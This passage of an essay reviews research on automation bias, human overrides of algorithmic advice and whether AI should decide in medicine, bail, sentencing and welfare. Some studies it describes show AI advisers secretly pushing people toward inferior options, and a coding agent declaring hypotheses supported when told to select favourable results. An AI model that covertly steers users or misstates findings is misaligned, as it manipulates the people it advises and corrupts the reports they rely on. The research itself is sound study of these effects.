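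But by then, the four earlier choices had largely settled the answer. Each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Using only the four coin flips, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They hadn't planned this analysis, and with so few analysts the 82% could be partly luck. The mechanism is still plausible, because the measure and method an analyst accepts produce an estimate, which the board's rule converts into a recommendation. A reviewer who checked only that last step would find no error in it.

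### How far the result extends

The sample was small and the data were synthetic. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. People might resist AI advice more in their own field, where they have firmer views and face the consequences. The team also registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for a 72-point effect on choices randomised by coin toss, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline results.

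The main limit is that the agent had instructions to take a side. The trial doesn't show how often people would follow an ordinary agent, which may lay out both options and leave the choice open. Ordinary agents do favor some options, though. Without an assigned view, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

That consistency could matter more than the influence on any one analyst. In the trial, different agents favoured different options, so their influence roughly cancelled out across the group. If everyone used the same agent, it would push them all the same way. Suppose analysts would split evenly on each of the four decisions without AI. Two of them would then agree on all four about 6% of the time. If a shared agent led 86% of analysts to choose the same option on each decision, that would rise to about a third. A ministry that commissioned two studies might take their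 agreement as confirmation. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, the researchers warn of such false consensus.

### Did the AI users do better work?

The trial also produced some results in AI's favour. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 50 used the agent and 11 chose to work without it. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used AI found serious methodological or coding flaws in six of the 11 unaided analyses (55%) and three of the 50 aided ones (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

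A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the analysts chose their own group, so the comparison can't establish that the agent caused it. People who turn down a coding agent in 2026 may differ in skill, habits or familiarity with current tools. A trial that randomised access would show whether the agent caused the gap, and the agent would probably still prevent some coding mistakes. If so, an office that banned such agents to protect its analysts' independence would achieve that but also get more faulty analyses.

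### Wrong labels on medical images

When questions have right answers, researchers can plant mistakes in the advice and count how many people follow them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how likely cancer is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

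Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group, but still misclassified over half of the images. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

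Detection software can harm the performance of skilled readers more than that of weak ones. The Transmitter describes an earlier study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that helps to detect cancers. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Weak readers would have missed those cancers anyway, so the software could not make them worse at finding them.

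Emely Rosbach and colleagues found a much lower rate among pathologists in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). They had 28 trained experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

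### Chatbots that give wrong answers

Language models can explain a wrong answer fluently, and people can ask them about almost anything. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call one result "cognitive surrender", when a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

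Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who used it also grew more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more deferred to it more, as did those who enjoyed effortful thinking less.

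The name is stronger than the data can support. Someone who believes a chatbot is usually right can sensibly accept its answer to a puzzle, and the participants had little reason to expect sabotage. Still, the 15-point loss shows that, with the chatbot available, they failed some puzzles they could have solved unaided.

Doctors show a similar loss. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and access to ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so the training didn't fully protect them.

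*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer a difficult question. Access to AI nearly eliminated their willingness to decline, whether they asked for its answer or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Accuracy fell by design, because the experiments used questions that the AI got wrong, so the loss of "I don't know" is the more general finding. In a benefits office, an officer who says "I don't know" could have a file sent to an investigator, and would lose that chance to refuse by no longer saying it.

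Other experiments have used deliberately bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated four ways of handling a financial or emotional problem before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, while others secretly promoted an inferior option, such as a product that would lock the buyer into a subscription. The share of people who preferred an inferior option rose by as much as 38 percentage points when the problem was financial and 20 when it was emotional. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of people who consulted the neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds of misleading adviser. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor way for an organisation to detect misleading advice.

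An AI assistant can make people worse at finding another AI's mistakes. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. They were right 62.5% of the time alone, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. The share of errors they caught when the AI was wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, but their overall accuracy changed little because they did better when the AI was right.

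### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore algorithms that would help them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts. All participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person, because they lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person after seeing a mistake.

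Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made numerical estimates and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from people. Professional forecasters gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

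The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, then asked them to commit in advance to one forecaster. Logg and colleagues gave people a single piece of advice and no record of failure. Chatbot users are usually in the second situation, since they see an answer but no list of past errors. Aversion is more likely in an office where everyone remembers a serious error by the system, such as cutting off a dying claimant's payments.

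How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that recommendations may fail to improve decisions if people ignore them selectively, and proposes judging the human, the AI and the two together by the errors each makes. For example, a reviewer may reject the system's good recommendations and accept its bad ones. A change in her overall trust would raise or lower her acceptance of both kinds, so to improve she has to tell the good recommendations from the bad ones.

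### Why the rates differ

The published rates run from 7% to 86%, and part of the gap is a matter of what researchers count.

| Experiment | What the AI supplied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Arguments for a randomly chosen option | Decisions that matched the agent's preference | 86% (50% by chance) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A category for each mammogram | Accuracy of very experienced readers with right and wrong suggestions | 82.3% and 45.5% |
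| Rosbach and colleagues | A numerical estimate | Cases in which wrong advice displaced a correct first answer | About 7% |
| Shaw and Nave | Chatbot answers to puzzles | Change in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −15 points |

The reviewer who confirmed 291 of 300 refusals missed 42 errors because she had seen the recommendations. Her rate of automation bias depends on which cases are counted: it is 14% of all cases, 70% of the 60 cases where the system was wrong, or 82% of the 51 errors she would have caught alone. A rate of 7% of all cases could therefore reflect a large effect on the cases where the advice is wrong, particularly if the AI is usually right.

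The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people defer to AI. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a data annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. This is the best experimental evidence that requiring a justification only when an officer disagrees, as the benefits office does with its six-minute form, would lead officers to miss errors they could have caught. The participants weren't officials, but an official with four minutes per file has at least as much reason to avoid the extra work.

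Attitudes to AI predicted performance in that experiment better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptical participants found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. This advantage depends on how many errors the AI makes. With a nearly perfect AI, sceptics would mostly waste time or introduce mistakes of their own. Incentives also help somewhat. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, people sought and followed AI advice less and said "I don't know" more often, though they still said it far less often than people without AI.

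Expertise seems to protect people mainly when there is an error to find. It helped the radiologists, and it also helped in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals who explained their reasoning aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. In the coin-flip trial, IT之家 reports that neither experience, education nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. Both options in that trial were valid, so there was no error for the analysts to catch.

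An AI can influence people without giving reasons. The mammography readers saw only a category, and their accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points. Nobody has compared a bare label with an argued case for the same answer on the kind of open-ended decision that Herdagdelen and colleagues studied. The result would matter to the benefits office, where officers currently see a number. A chatbot that explained each score might help an officer catch errors, or it might give her a well-worded reason to stop a payment that she then mistakes for her own.

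## Comparisons of accuracy and the case for letting the AI decide

Most of these experiments measured the harm caused when people accept wrong advice. People can also cause harm by rejecting good advice, and any rule that gives them the final decision lets them do so.

The case for letting the AI decide starts with decisions that depend on an uncertain fact, such as which disease a patient has or whether a defendant will return for trial. If a system judges that fact better than a doctor or a judge does, people who overrule it will, on average, make the outcome worse. A patient may get the wrong diagnosis, or a defendant may sit in jail awaiting a trial she would have attended. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people in the United States each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of that harm but doctors'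 overrides cancelled the gain, about 80,000 more people a year would die or be permanently disabled than if doctors could not overrule it.

A person who is less accurate than a system can still improve its results, as the benefits reviewer did with her nine overrides. Anyone arguing for letting the AI decide must therefore show both that it judges better and that people's overrides do more harm than good.

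### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the first systematic comparison in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Compared with the formulas, experienced clinicians did no better than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did worse when they had interviewed the person.

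Meehl also described the best case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. It would be sensible to ignore the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many such exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone.

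### The bail study

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges in New York City decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail, and at the time state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and record. In their simulation, following the algorithm would have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances.

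Comparing an algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well, which leaves 80. The lenient judge released all of those 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80.

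This check covers only people whom a lenient judge released. The 41.9% figure also requires releasing people whom judges jailed, so it depends on an estimate of how those people would have behaved. A judge might have had a good reason that isn't in the file, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But when Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that only predicted what judges would do, its decisions were better than the judges' own. The extra information judges had seems mostly to have added noise. This is fairly direct evidence against judges overriding the algorithm, although no court had actually followed it.

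### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The hard cases are 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file gives a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model makes up a result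 consistent with the rest of the case. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the right diagnosis. MAI-DxO is a single language model playing a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another objects to expensive tests of little value.

The simulation leaves out much of medical practice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that the simulation couldn't establish patient outcomes. Physicians without reference materials scored only 22% on the hard cases, so the gap depends partly on how much help they get. The simulated case file also has an answer to every clear question, while real patients forget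 things and describe them badly. And because each of the 304 puzzles ends in a known diagnosis, they can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

A hospital would normally send such puzzles to specialists, who might close much of the 47-point gap. The system still leads by 33 points on the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday work. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

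None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a physician saw MAI-DxO's answer and could overrule it.

### What happens when people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It distinguishes augmentation, where the combination beats people alone, from synergy, where it also beats AI alone. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

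The meta-analysis "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI alone outperformed people (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these figures mostly measure the effect of letting people override the AI.

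The first two rows below come from one set of experiments with the same interface and equally accurate AI. The third comes from a randomised trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez describes, and its figures are scores for diagnostic reasoning on written cases.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
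| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who overrides the AI's answer either corrects an error or creates one. In every 100 reviews, people created about four more errors than they corrected. On the bird task, they improved on the AI by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. In the GPT-4 trial, the model scored 18 points higher than physicians working without it, but physicians who had its help gained only two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

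Combinations of people and AI showed a performance loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, though this gain might be due to chance). Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

The pattern has continued with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read newer studies, covering 420 papers by October 2026. Augmentation was 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the human or AI alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and the studies varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

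Some of the loss may come from how researchers design the experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect either way among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same studies and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. The finding is tentative, but it fits the benefits reviewer who never hears how her refusals fare on appeal, and her overrides might improve if somebody told her. Until reviewers get such feedback, the evidence favours the accuracy argument wherever the AI is clearly better than the people checking it.

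### Labels measure part of what a decision is for

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing decisions with a recorded label. In the bail study, the label was whether the defendant came back to court. A judge may also care whether a defendant would lose her job in jail or has children with nobody else to look after them. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem and checked other outcomes. The algorithm still did better than the judges on these, including violent crime, but court files don't record what happened to defendants' children.

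A correct diagnosis is also only part of what a doctor provides. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a study in which all 21 language models tested named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the other diseases that could explain the symptoms. A doctor needs that list, for example, to rule out a heart attack before treating someone for indigestion.

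This reply supports leaving the decision to a human only if people actually consider what the label omits. A judge might jail a mother because she seemed evasive, without thinking about the effect on her children. Researchers can also improve the label, for example by recording whether defendants kept their jobs, so that the accuracy argument covers more of the decision.

### Value conflicts have no accuracy score

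The two main figures from the bail study describe different uses of the same algorithm. A city could use it to prevent a quarter of missed appearances, to release two in five of the defendants it now jails, or to do some of each. Better predictions would make all of these options more attractive, but the city would still need another basis for choosing among them.

Diagnosis involves similar choices. In the test that Nori and colleagues describe, one version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at $2,397 per case, and another diagnosed 85.5% correctly at $7,184. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore costs about $85,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on how serious the disease is, who pays, and what else the money could buy.

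But such conflicts give people a reason to set the threshold, not to decide every case. Once a legislature has decided how many missed appearances it will tolerate to keep one person out of jail, an algorithm can apply that policy to each defendant. A judge who overrides it may be replacing the legislature's values with her own. The reply is stronger when the right balance differs from person to person, as when one patient would rather have another biopsy than risk a missed cancer and another wouldn't. But then the patient should decide, and a doctor who overrules the AI on her behalf could get her values wrong too.

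### When everyone gets the same error

A second opinion helps little when everyone uses the same system, as in the earlier example of the three offices. Average accuracy can hide this problem, because a system that always misses one rare disease may still be more accurate than doctors on average.

AI judgments are not always so uniform. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested the concern that researchers who rely on AI will all analyse data in the same way. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex. Both agents' estimates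 were mostly close to the humans'.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but the two agents' analyses were more like each other than like the human teams' analyses. The researchers measured how many methodological choices two analyses share, as a fraction of all the choices made in either. The median was 0.55 between the two agents, 0.45 between Codex and the humans, and 0.38 between Claude Code and the humans. Both agents also drew on a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. An office that asks two companies' models for separate opinions may therefore get opinions that are less independent than it expects.

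The agents' conclusions were less stable than their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose from three to five. If a ministry sent one slanted instruction to all its offices, the offices might all report the same wrong conclusion even if they used different methods. In the coin-flip trial, an agent without an assigned view made the same five choices in 91% of runs, so variety across many analyses doesn't guarantee variety in what an agent recommends, and a fixed scoring system like the benefits office's has no variety.

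People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve its decisions, because they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of humans and AI models did better than either kind alone, since their errors partly cancelled out. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, two doctors answer independently, and the majority wins. If each doctor is right 70% of the time, the group is right 82.6% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 74.4%, which is worse than the AI alone. In this example, the doctors help only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time.

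Such groups count each member's separate answer, while an override lets one person replace the AI's answer after seeing it. The danger of shared errors is therefore a better reason to collect independent judgments than to let an official make the final decision.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people would want a human to decide even if every error were rarer without one. They think that a state may jail someone or stop her income only if a person decides to do it and answers for it. The law professor Aziz Huq examined this claim in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and considered four ways to justify it:

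- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People might have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and hearing the reasons.
- Machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned, or too little tailored to the individual, to count as proper acts of the state.
- Machine decisions might harm third parties or society.

Huq concluded that none of these supports a general right. Human officials are often inaccurate, and they generalise from one person to another. Many give no hearing, or give reasons that don't reflect how they decided. Huq would instead let people enforce in court a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover due process, privacy and discrimination. Officials would still make the decisions that prediction tools can't technically handle.

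These doubts are convincing if the right is meant to produce better decisions or better reasons, since an office could test both and might find that the machine does better. They are less convincing against Susienka's view that when a decision is made, someone should take responsibility for the particular person it affects. That view doesn't depend on the official being more accurate, so comparisons of accuracy can't refute it.

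Requiring a human decision has a drawback that its defenders should acknowledge. If the largest estimate in the bail study is right, 419 of every 1,000 people New York's judges detained could have been released without increasing missed appearances. Many of them would probably have preferred release by an algorithm to detention by a judge who took full responsibility for it. A court could reduce this harm by letting the algorithm release people without a hearing but requiring a judge's decision before anyone goes to jail. Defendants would then still get a human decision when the state proposes to do something serious to them. Judges could still release people the algorithm rated as risky, and some of those people would miss their trials.

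### Which decisions the accuracy argument covers

The case for letting the AI decide is strongest when a decision depends on a single fact that somebody can later verify, when people agree on how bad each kind of error is, and when a trial has shown that overriding the AI makes results worse. Screening people with diabetes for eye disease nearly meets these conditions. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 patients in which a system working without a specialist's check detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. The main burden of a false alarm is an extra eye examination for the patient. A missed case is more serious, but the clinic can screen the patient again, and it can measure how often specialists' checks would have caught the cases the system missed.

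For harder diagnoses, the argument supports relying on the AI to name the disease once hospital trials confirm results like MAI-DxO's, but not to decide which treatment a patient should accept. In bail cases, it supports letting the AI predict whether a defendant will miss court. If a legislature has set the risk threshold for release, it also supports leaving much of the release decision to the AI, but it doesn't support letting the AI set that threshold. It justifies detention without a judge only for people who think the state owes a defendant nothing more than an accurate prediction.

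The benefits office makes both factual decisions and decisions that depend partly on values. Records show whether a claimant's wages exceeded the limit, and an officer who gets this wrong more often than the system has no good reason to overrule it. Whether she had a good excuse for missing an appointment depends partly on what the office should forgive. The system could only be trained and scored on what earlier officers decided, so a perfect score would mean it had learned to repeat their judgments, including the harsh ones.

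## Studies of AI advice in actual use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments and simulations, in which nobody was jailed or lost a payment because of the advice. Courts, job centres and hospitals have records of how people used advice in real cases, but these are hard to interpret because people may follow advice because the tool is good, or override it out of prejudice. The most informative studies compare similar cases that received different advice because of a new law, a cutoff on a points scale or a programming fault.

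### Judges and risk scores

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Release without a money payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could depart from it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases, found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court appearances and crimes by released defendants also rose. The New York bail simulation had projected far fewer people in jail with no more missed appearances. It used a different tool, and it also replaced the judges' decisions, whereas Kentucky's judges still made their own.

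*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a study of Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found that the gap in jail rates between Black and white defendants grew after the law. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap once she allowed for different trends across regions, so researchers disagree about the overall effect. Albright's result still shows why a high override rate isn't proof of careful judgment.

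Virginia's records show more about what judges were trying to do. From 2002, courts there used a checklist to score people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, adding points for factors such as age, sex, unemployment and earlier convictions. The cutoff was chosen to pick out the lowest-risk quarter. If a defendant scored below it, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or a shorter jail term than the sentencing guidelines would otherwise suggest.

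In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants whose risk scores were just below the cutoff for recommending alternative punishment with those just above it. A difference of about one point barely changes how likely someone is to reoffend, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff must come mostly from the recommendation. Defendants who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for alternative punishment received it.

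This influence is much weaker than in the coin-flip trial, where an agent's preference changed analysts' choices by 72 points. The judges had their own views about sentencing and had to answer for the results, while the analysts were working on a fictional farm problem with no right answer. Virginia's judges could also easily ignore the tick without giving a written reason. They had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the guidelines, and the risk tool had widened the guidelines to include both the usual jail term and the alternative. The benefits office's six-minute form, by contrast, makes advice harder to reject.

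Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the tool was introduced. Judges had shifted jail time from people with low scores to people with high scores, but total jail time stayed the same, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. As in Kentucky, judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason reoffending didn't fall is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so it raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. Counting these overrides as prediction errors would make the judges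 look worse at predicting, although they probably knew the risk and had another aim. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

Judges also used this discretion to depart from the tool's advice in less defensible ways. In the courts that responded most to the tool, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants who had the same score. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the gap widened, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) summarises another study, of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, which reported markedly less jail time for low-risk offenders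 and apparent discrimination against Black offenders. The drop for low-risk offenders is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that total jail time didn't change, because people with higher scores got more.

Judges can also agree with a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Virginia had a separate tool for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet average sentences fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they used scores strategically when facing competing pressures. If a judge already wants to be lenient and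 cites a low score as cover, the record will show agreement even though she didn't defer to the score.

### Job centres in Poland and a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on their answers in an interview. The category determined what help a person could get, and people in the third could get very little. The clerk who held the interview could change the category. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report from the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The foundation blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

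Those reasons are plausible, but clerks would have chosen some of the categories anyway, and the figure may not capture all resistance. A clerk who disagreed with a category could have recorded an answer differently to get another category from the computer, which the statistics would count as agreement.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had a better test, because a software fault had given some workers the wrong advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on everyone involved. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that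 the software had been reading some of the records as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers took the tool into account but didn't follow it blindly. Of the calls that should have carried the mandatory label according to the recalculated score, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of all calls that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

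Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When social workers then visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls and 15% of the others. The recalculated score is only another prediction, but the visits suggest that the families in the underestimated calls did have more need of help.

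The workers could have reached the right decision without noticing that a score was wrong. They had listened to the call, which the software did not analyze, and could have given the score little weight. The result for the family is the same either way, but the study doesn't show people detecting software errors. The fault went undiscovered for some time while the workers worked around it.

Several differences could explain why these workers departed from the advice so much more often than the Polish clerks:

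- **Information.** The workers could open the county's full records, which still held the correct values. A Polish clerk had the unemployed person sitting opposite, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.
- **Time and practice.** The workers had time to look through the records, and had learned to do so before any score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.
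- **Permission.** Workers needed approval to close a high-scoring call but could investigate a low-scoring one on their own authority. The errors they corrected best were the ones they could correct without asking anyone.

Nobody varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Fear of missing an abused child could also explain why workers were better at correcting low scores. A study of Maryland courts that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern. When clerical mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but followed those that were too lenient for violent offences. People in both places corrected errors in one direction more than the other, so a reviewer who catches one kind of error may still miss many of the other.

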